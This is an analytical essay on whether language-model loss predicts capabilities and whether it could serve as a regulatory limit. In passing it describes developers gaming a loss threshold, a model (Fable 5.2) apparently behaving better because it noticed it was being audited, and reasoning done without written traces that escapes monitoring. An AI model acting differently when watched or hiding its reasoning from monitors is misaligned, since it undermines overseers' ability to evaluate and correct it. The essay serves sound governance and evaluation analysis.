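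Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects its correlation with training computation, using five families of base models and twelve benchmarks. They computed the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Even fewer did when they used accuracy. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

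The problem remains even if the test gives partial credit. The Brier score, which penalises a model by the squared errors in its probabilities for the options, was about as hard to predict as the share. In the example above, it also gets worse, rising from 0.50 to 0.62. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Extra probability on one wrong option can change an answer while a loss of probability on another changes nothing, so the two don't cancel.

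On a question with four options, the model is guaranteed to choose correctly if the correct option has more than half of the total probability on the four, and guaranteed to choose wrongly if it has less than a quarter. Between those thresholds, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. I therefore expect loss to be most misleading about questions that a model is partway through learning, which are the ones forecasters care about most. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also predicting the probability of each wrong option. Those probabilities tend to rise with the correct option's, but they vary by several orders of magnitude for any given value of it, and the paper leaves open whether such forecasts would work.

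### How many benchmarks follow a predictable curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores lay close to a straight line on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, went up and then down, were very noisy, showed no visible trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

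Models with lower loss may still score better on some of the 61% of tasks counted as failures, because even a sudden rise in scores counts as a failure, since it can't be predicted from smaller models. The 46 tasks also come from a single set of experiments. The 61% figure is best read as a warning against assuming a smooth curve without checking the particular task.

The text used to measure loss can also change which models seem to score better at a given loss, even though the models and their answers stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models from the earlier study that had trained on C4 with those that had trained on RedPajama, another collection of web text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score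 much higher for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

A model trained on more code will predict code better, which lowers its loss without necessarily helping it answer questions about a story. Forecasters therefore have to choose which text to measure loss on, and no text is neutral for comparing models with different training data.

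The design of an experiment can also make the relationship between loss and benchmark scores look irregular. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose cleanly as loss fell in one study but not in the other, which used fewer answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments could probably reveal a clear trend in a few such cases.

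### Present scores and potential

Models from different developers also differ in how much relevant training they have had before they are tested on a benchmark. One may have trained on thousands of exam-style questions and another on hardly any. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this difference in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model in the same way on each benchmark's own training examples.

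The researchers also measured each model's loss, in bits per byte, on encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and posts from a question-and-answer site. All the text dated from 2025, after the models had come out. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

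| Loss ranking | Score ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | As released | 0.48 | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.74 | 87% |
| Base models as released | After fine-tuning | 0.78 | 89% |
| Instruction-tuned models as released | After fine-tuning | 0.51 | 76% |

When Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's results over all the texts and all the benchmarks, agreement between loss and benchmark scores rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Agreement among the benchmarks also rose after fine-tuning, from 0.52 to 0.76, so ranking models by loss predicted their order on a benchmark about as well as ranking them by another benchmark did.

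In the third row of the table, the loss was measured before fine-tuning. Suppose base model A predicts text better than base model B, but B has had much more practice with multiple-choice questions. B may well score higher today, but if both get the same practice, A will probably overtake it. A base model's loss therefore seems to be good evidence of what it can do after suitable training, and weaker evidence of what it does now. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own paperwork could reasonably start with the one that has the lowest loss, but if it wants to use a model as it is, it should test the model's answers.

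Loss is a poor guide even to the potential of an instruction-tuned model, which developers have trained to follow requests. That training tends to improve benchmark scores while making ordinary text harder for the model to predict.

There are some reasons for caution about the high numbers. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and it is fairly easy to rank models that differ so much in size. Agreement could be lower among models with similar abilities. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. That makes sense if the aim is to prepare every model properly, but it may also have removed some of the cases where the rankings disagree. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required the model to write an answer.

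Potential might be more useful to measure for a safety limit, because someone could supply the missing training later. But the result would have to hold for the relevant dangerous tasks.

### Statistics from worked solutions

Most of a general web corpus has little to do with olympiad mathematics, so it seems natural to predict mathematics scores from how well a model predicts good solutions to mathematics problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a version of this that replaces loss with a larger set of statistics.

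Patel and colleagues run the model over an expert's solution under teacher forcing and record ten quantities at each token, including the ordinary loss, whether the expert's token was the model's first choice, whether it was among the top five, and how uncertain the model was. They average each quantity in eight ways that weight tokens differently, which yields 80 candidate measures from a single pass. The "experts" in these tests were strong language models, and the researchers kept solutions that reached a wrong answer, so the results don't yet show how well solutions by human specialists would work.

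| Decision | Test | Result with the new measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model to use | Rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks | Rank correlation of 0.81 | 0.36 for loss on web text |
| Which data to train on | Use tiny models to rank 25 text collections for a model with a billion parameters | More than 85% of pairs in the right order | Testing answers directly took about 10,000 times the computation to match |
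| Whether to continue a training run | Predict final scores on ten benchmarks from about the first 6% of the run | Average error of 2.4 points | 5.9 points for loss on web text |

The first comparison puts loss at a slight disadvantage. The 0.81 comes from a weighted combination of all 80 measures, and Patel and colleagues chose the weights using the scores of many of the same models on four other benchmarks. The weights could therefore reflect traits common to strong models, while the loss on web text was not adjusted using those scores. The best single measure, picked in the same way, reached only 0.54, which is better than 0.36 but not good enough to choose a model with much confidence.

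Measuring loss on more relevant text is also not enough. A method called rBridge computes a weighted loss on expert solutions, and its correlation was only 0.33. Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar with seven models that could solve almost none of the problems they were given. They compared a ranking of the models by loss on reference solutions with a ranking based on thousands of attempts per problem. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.33, about what two attempts per problem would give. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. However, the target ranking on that exam may itself be unclear, since it changed a lot when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 50 attempts succeeded.

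The single measure Patel and colleagues' procedure picked most often was whether the model's top-ranked token matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens. This fits the earlier examples of greedy decoding, where the answer depended on which token ranked first.

The other two results are promising but narrow. The data-selection test used ten fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks and a small target model. The forecasts during training came from one model with seven billion parameters. In those forecasts, the new measures had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but loss on web text beat them on three. The best measure also varied between settings. A developer can deal with that by trying several, but a shared standard would require choosing one before anyone knew which worked best.

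### Compressed models

Developers also commonly use loss to check a model's quality after compressing it to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, and pruning sets many of them to zero. All the versions come from the same original model, so differences in pretraining data can't explain why loss and benchmark scores disagree.

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about a company was positive or negative. Others were questions about finance, most of which required calculations from reports and tables. The original model had a perplexity of 7.22 on Wikipedia text and average scores of 65.4 on classification and 62.7 on the questions.

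| Method | Type | Perplexity | Points lost on classification | Points lost on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

For classification, ranking the six methods by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by score. The rankings differ for numerical questions, where GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but the largest drop in score of any quantization method. Someone who chose GPTQ over AWQ for its lower perplexity would lose almost four points on numerical questions. Ye and colleagues think GPTQ may preserve general language understanding better than multi-step calculation because it adjusts the model using a sample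 of generic text. When they replaced that sample with examples of financial tasks, GPTQ regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on numerical questions, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Perplexity ranks the methods mostly correctly on numerical questions. It puts 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order, and one of its two mistakes involves a difference of less than half a point. It also correctly ranks the two pruned models last. I think the more serious problem is that one number can't show which abilities have declined. The model pruned with Wanda lost less than a third of its classification score but about two thirds of its score on numerical questions. On FinQA, where a model has to find figures in a financial report and combine them, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 6.7%.

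Some of the damage from pruning appeared only when the models generated text. The original models hit the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of questions in most cases, while the worst pruned version hit it on about 45%. Ye and colleagues found that these answers contained repetition and reasoning that had gone off track, with no final answer. A teacher-forced test on Wikipedia text can't reveal this kind of failure directly.

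## What loss misses when models are trained further after pretraining

A base model's loss is a better measure of its potential than of what the finished model can do, because developers train models further after pretraining and the base model's loss does not reflect that training. Until late 2026, outsiders could not see how much this mattered at the leading laboratories, which kept their losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published theirs. Comparing those losses with the models' test scores shows that some large gains in ability came with almost no change in loss.

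### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The company measured them all on the same held-out code from its codebase. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, is the source of the more exact values in this table. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the true tokens.

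| Model | Loss in nats per token | Average probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These small differences per token add up over a long text. Astra's loss is 0.143 nats per token lower than GPT-4o's. If both models use the same tokens, a typical 100-token piece of this code is about 1.6 million times as probable under Astra as under GPT-4o.

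Pachocki argues that loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate the way benchmarks do once models get nearly everything right. Loss could also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which may carry its own risks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of progress in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027. The past advances are convergent evidence for loss as a measure of ability. The 2027 forecast is more speculative because nobody has shown at what loss a model starts to make such discoveries.

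Pachocki also concedes four weaknesses, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Losses are hard to compare between laboratories. They are not tied to evaluations that a developer could act on, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. They leave out advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

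### The steeper decline in 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the curve two days later. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it and found that loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times. At the fitted rates, loss fell further in the nine months after February 2026 (0.12 nats) than in the three years before (0.07).

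The flat part of the curve may be misleading, because the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split this code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could hide progress between 2023 and 2025, but it could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

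OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Chance alone is a limited worry because all the models predicted the same code, so an unusually difficult file would tend to raise all their losses together. Unrepresentative code would be a bigger problem. Recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss may have fallen faster on code than on other writing.

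Ivanov tested that last possibility on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their losses on three datasets each of web text, code and assorted other material, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his results changed little whichever one he used. This makes the choice of code less worrying, but it doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI. Losses on individual datasets agreed less well than losses on the mixtures of three, and OpenAI's curve uses only one dataset.

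Anthropic's curve provides a partial check, because a different company measured it on different data. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025, Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model had 0.225 that November. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two models, 0.025 a year between the next two, and 0.043 a year between the last two. Although the loss values can't be compared with OpenAI's, the shapes of the curves can, and Anthropic's also gets steeper in 2026. METR agrees that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster that year, but finds the speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

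This difference fits a fairly ordinary explanation of the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, Spud, that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then caught up quickly using ideas and computing power it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, the newer models do predict code much better, but the steep line is a poor forecast of the years ahead.

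### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 and compared the OpenAI losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index combines many benchmarks into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, choosing the values that best fit all the known results, so a model doesn't need to be run on every benchmark. The points are not percentages, and the quality of the index is limited by the quality of its benchmarks.

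| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length in writing before they answer. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002 nats. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

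Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, respectively.

These cases support Kaplan's argument best, but loss does better over a wider range. It orders seven of the table's ten pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and it ties one. It does better still on the seven Claude models from 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both figures, ordering 20 of 21 pairs correctly. The exception is an unreleased model from August that had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). Anthropic probably trained these models in fairly similar ways after pretraining, which would explain why loss works so well for them. However, ordering the models by date would have worked about as well, so this is weak evidence that the falling loss caused the rising scores.

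*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. The minimum holds only with competent post-training, since a base model with an excellent loss may follow instructions badly. With that condition, Kaplan's conclusion seems a fair reading of the figures. We can expect a new model with a loss of 0.75 on OpenAI's code to be very capable. But we can't tell from a loss of 0.90 whether a model is closer to GPT-4o or to o3, and later methods might take a model with the same loss well beyond o3.

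### Speeding up at different times

Improvements in loss and ability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat in that period. In 2026 their loss began to fall several times faster, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a change in trend at that time.

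Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed on December 5 for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Both indices let a model write at length, so they reflect both abilities, while loss measures only the first. Suppose a company's index score rises by 12 points every year. In one year, 10 of the points come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better prediction, and in the next year the split is reversed. The loss curve would bend sharply between the two years, while the index would keep rising at the same rate.

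The three researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, in a type of note that METR reviews less than its reports. If it is right, a benchmark that makes models answer immediately should follow loss more closely than one that lets them reason first. There is already some evidence for this. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that the range of tasks its models can do without written reasoning grows as loss falls. This also matters for safety, because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning, and a model that can do more without writing anything down is harder to monitor. Loss may be more informative than a general index about how much a model can do without written reasoning.

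### How fast models improve at the same loss

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that ability can rise without a fall in loss, but one company's models can't show how much of overall progress happens this way. Ivanov estimated it from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula:

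index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here "loss" is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and the score is the finished model's. The constant of interest is c, which estimates how much higher a model scores than one released a year earlier whose base model has the same loss.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), and c came to 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% mentioned earlier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If loss had stayed fixed and everything else had continued as before, the models would have improved about half as fast.

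Release date is a stand-in for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the good fit does not mean that post-training caused the 6.9 points. Later developers may have had better reinforcement learning methods, but they may also have trained on answers from stronger closed models or on material resembling the benchmarks. Some base models may also have improved in ways the loss did not capture. Nineteen models is a small sample, and models from the same laboratory are not independent. Ivanov found that restricting the data to one laboratory could change the estimate substantially, though 52% stayed within the error bars. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for his computer.

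All 19 were already reasoning models, so the estimate of 6.9 points a year leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same loss and scored 10.5 points higher, a rate of about 16 points a year. This is only one pair, and Anthropic's internal scale may differ from Epoch's, but it suggests that progress at a fixed loss can be much faster than the estimate when someone finds a new way to use a base model. Ivanov doubts for a similar reason that the estimate would hold under a limit on loss, since laboratories would then focus on the methods still allowed.

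### What later training needs from pretraining

Post-training improves some base models far more than others. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers shows why. The model writes several solutions, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the ones that passed. If no solution ever passes, there is nothing to reinforce. A base model that gives the correct solutions to a problem a total probability of 1% has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts. If the total probability is one in ten million, a hundred attempts will almost certainly find none.

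*The Coverage Principle* (2025) turns this into a theory of what pretraining contributes. A model has good coverage if it gives good answers enough probability that a reasonable number of attempts will find them. More exactly, the paper considers a prompt x and a response y drawn from the data, and measures how often the model's probability for y is too low by a factor of N or more:

coverage failure at N = P[ p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x) ≥ N ]

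Here p is the true probability of the response and q is the probability the model gives it. A lower value of the measure means better coverage. N corresponds roughly to how many attempts one can make. The paper shows that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the best, to succeed.

Coverage and loss can rank two models differently. Suppose there are ten problems, each with a single correct solution.

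| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.9 on nine problems, one in a million on the tenth | 0.1 on all ten |
| Average loss per solution, in nats | 1.48 | 2.30 |
| Correct on the first attempt | 81% | 10% |
| Correct at least once in 100 attempts | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Coverage failure at N = 100 | 10% | 0% |

Model A has the lower loss and is far more useful today. But Model B has some successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce on all ten problems, while Model A will probably never solve the tenth unless practice on the others carries over to it. Model A's disadvantage would be hard to see from its loss, or even from its current score.

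A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage, but the guarantee is weak for long answers. If the mismatch between the model and the data adds up to K nats over a whole response, then

coverage failure at N ≤ K ÷ (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

With K = 1 and N = 1,000, at most 17% of responses can be badly covered. But K adds up the mismatch over every token, so a mismatch of only 0.05 nats per token gives K = 50 for a 1,000-token response. The formula's limit is then above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A thousand slightly wrong guesses about wording can add as much to K as a few fatal mistakes in the reasoning.

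The paper's main result is more encouraging, showing that next-token training tends to produce good coverage anyway, and that coverage on new examples improves faster than loss, without the same dependence on length. This may be why ordinary pretraining prepares models so well for later training, and why base-model loss predicted scores after equal fine-tuning in the Train-before-Test experiments. It is also a plausible explanation for GPT-4o and o3. A base model with a loss of about 0.90 may already have assigned correct reasoning a small but usable probability, which reinforcement learning then raised.

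Coverage is harder to measure than loss, because someone must first decide what counts as a good answer to each kind of question. It can also change after pretraining. A developer can fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, making correct answers likely where they were once very rare. The published loss of the original base model wouldn't reflect this improvement.

### What happens when loss becomes a limit

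Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. Using loss to set limits is a demanding test of its validity, because a limit gives developers a reason to break the connection between loss and ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

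A model's loss can rise without changing its answers. Suppose the limit is 0.80 and a company has a model with a loss of 0.761. The company mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 5%. This raises the loss by up to 0.051 nats per token, which can take it to about 0.81. But the mixing scales every token's probability by the same factor and adds the same small amount to each, so the top-ranked token stays the same and the model writes exactly the same answers under greedy decoding.

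An auditor would easily find that trick, as well as the model that never writes the letter Z. Kaplan is more concerned about choices that look like ordinary engineering. Developers usually lower a model's loss towards the end of pretraining by making smaller and smaller adjustments to it. A company could change that schedule, train partly for a goal other than next-token prediction, or stop caring whether its training data matched the format of the test. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such changes could raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. They would also cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a good pretraining loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than a change in training.

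Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agree that companies could game a limit. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to give the model extra training that would bring out any hidden abilities. They think a harder problem is that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to use an unusual tokenizer, and an auditor then couldn't be sure whether the resulting higher loss was deliberate.

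A limit could also change the relationship between loss and ability without anyone cheating. Kaplan's third objection is that laboratories would use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. Models with the same loss would then become more capable over time, and he thinks they might also be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports the company's view that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also seemed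 aware of being tested more often than the other models did, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit.

Kaplan still calls loss an "excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a better guide to ability than training compute, which some laws use to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that were the most capable of their time, because training algorithms had improved so much. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of ability measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

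Larsen and colleagues favour even a simple limit on loss, though they think other proposals for slowing AI development would work better. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and the companies could then amend the standard. They think the limit would be incomplete, because loss misses some progress, but not harmful, since a first agreement could make it easier to add limits on post-training. They are also not very worried about comparing laboratories, because a third party could assemble a shared test set. That would remove the differences in test text, but the problem of comparing tokenizers would remain.

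This case for a limit assumes much less about loss than Pachocki's description of it as a measure of intelligence does. Loss doesn't have to rank models correctly, as long as keeping it from falling further slows progress enough to justify the limit. Ivanov's estimate suggests that it could, if open-weight models are a good guide to those of the leading laboratories. Larsen and colleagues themselves raise a larger doubt: they think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build even more capable ones without crossing the limit.

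## Dense text and the few words that carry a fact

Predicting the next token is what a language model does, so in some uses loss directly measures the behaviour people want, whereas benchmark forecasts and safety limits use it as a stand-in for something else a model might do. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts this defence of loss for dense text, meaning continuous text in which nearby passages share a topic, names and wording, but rejects it for sparse facts, such as a preference or correction that a user mentions once. Much of the difference depends on how many tokens the desired behaviour involves.

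### When prediction is the task

Next-token loss is most clearly a valid measure for compression, because a model with 5% lower loss makes the compressed file about 5% smaller. A comma and a digit of an account number each add to the loss according to the bits they take up, which is the right way to count them when the goal is a smaller file.

Next-token loss comes close to measuring how well a model does text completion. When a phone suggests the next word, the writer accepts it or types something else, and the next suggestion depends on the words the writer chose. The model therefore always has the true preceding text, as in teacher forcing. The measure is still slightly off because the phone shows only the top few suggestions. If the right word's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss improves but the suggestions may stay the same.

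The argument also applies to a model that adapts to a document as it is being written. Suppose a lawyer is drafting a 300-page contract that calls one company "the Supplier" and numbers its clauses in an unusual way. If the lawyer's completion tool learns these conventions from the first 50 pages, it will predict the other 250 better, and a lower loss on those pages is direct evidence of the improvement the lawyer wants.

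In all these cases, the test text has to resemble the text in use. A completion tool for nurses needs to be tested on nursing notes, abbreviations included, because a model with a low loss on Wikipedia may have a high loss on those notes. If doses make up 2% of the tokens in the test notes, they get only 2% of the weight in the average, even if they are what nurses most want the tool to complete.

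### One decisive word in a thousand

An assistant's user may care about a single token. Suppose a traveller told an assistant that she flies from Gatwick, and a later 1,000-token itinerary names the airport in one token. If an update to the model raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.90, the loss on the token falls by ln 90, or 4.50 nats, but the mean loss over the itinerary falls by only 0.0045 nats.

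A different update leaves the airport's probability unchanged but lowers the loss on each of the other 999 tokens by 0.01 nats, which is the effect of raising a token's probability from 0.400 to 0.404. The mean loss falls by about 0.01, more than twice as much as before, so the second update looks better even though the model is no more likely to predict the airport. The mean loss can fall even when the model gets much worse at predicting the airport. If an update makes the same small improvement to the 999 tokens but lowers the airport's probability from 0.90 to 0.01, the mean loss still falls by 0.0055.

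*MemLLM* (Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) gave the open model Mistral-7B a database of facts to search while predicting text. It measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and separately on "target" names, which a stored fact about something already mentioned in the article could help predict. This table converts the perplexities into differences in loss.

| Change to the model | Fall in loss on all text, in nats | Fall in loss on target names, in nats |
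|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on similar text, with the database switched off | 0.153 | 0.011 |
| Switching on a database filled from Wikipedia | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Supplying only the right name, just before it is needed | 0.131 | 1.078 |

The last two rows both start from the fine-tuned model without its database. Fine-tuning lowered the overall loss about eight times as much as the database did, but the database lowered the loss on target names about fourteen times as much as fine-tuning did. A developer who looked only at the overall figure might have dropped the database because it seemed to help so little. Modarressi and colleagues could see its value because people had already marked the names and relations in their test articles, and most text has no such labels.

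### Finding the words that depend on distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found a way to pick out decisive tokens automatically. At the time, developers often cited low perplexity as evidence that their models could handle inputs of 32,000 tokens or even millions. Yet models with low perplexity often failed to find information in a long input. Veličković and colleagues cite a study in which models kept a low perplexity even when they could not access the relevant information.

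Fang and colleagues began with LongEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of lines and then must give the number from one of them. The reference answer repeats the wording of the question before it reaches the number. They tested two models at input lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens and compared accuracy with perplexity on the number and perplexity on the repeated wording. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the wording barely did, which makes sense because a model could predict the wording without having read the list.

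In ordinary text, nobody has marked which tokens are like the number. Fang and colleagues therefore computed each token's probability twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens:

long-short difference = ln p(token | all preceding text) − ln p(token | last 4,096 tokens)

A token counts as a key token if this difference is above 2 and its log-probability with all the text is above −2. The first condition means the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability of at least 0.135, which leaves out tokens that are hard to predict even with all the text. Suppose a report introduces an official on page 2 and names her again on page 60. If her name has a probability of 0.6 with the whole report and 0.05 without the early pages, the difference is 2.48 and the name counts. If the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.005,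 the difference is larger, 2.77, but the name doesn't count because 0.08 is below 0.135.

LongPPL is perplexity on the key tokens alone. A strong model chooses these tokens, and every model under test is then scored on them. Fang and colleagues used 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. In a sample of such reports, distant text strongly affected fewer than 10% of the tokens. Fang and colleagues compared three measures with scores on the long-input benchmarks LongEval, LongBench and RULER. A useful measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores.

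| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, with more weight on those that distant text helps | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

On two of the three benchmarks, models with worse ordinary perplexity tended to score slightly higher. Giving extra weight to the helpful tokens (middle row) improved the correlation much less than dropping all the others did, which shows how strongly the other tokens dilute the signal.

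A training experiment supports the idea that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that distant text helps to predict. The model's accuracy on LongEval reached 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. With other models, texts and methods of extending the input, the gain ranged from zero to 18 points.

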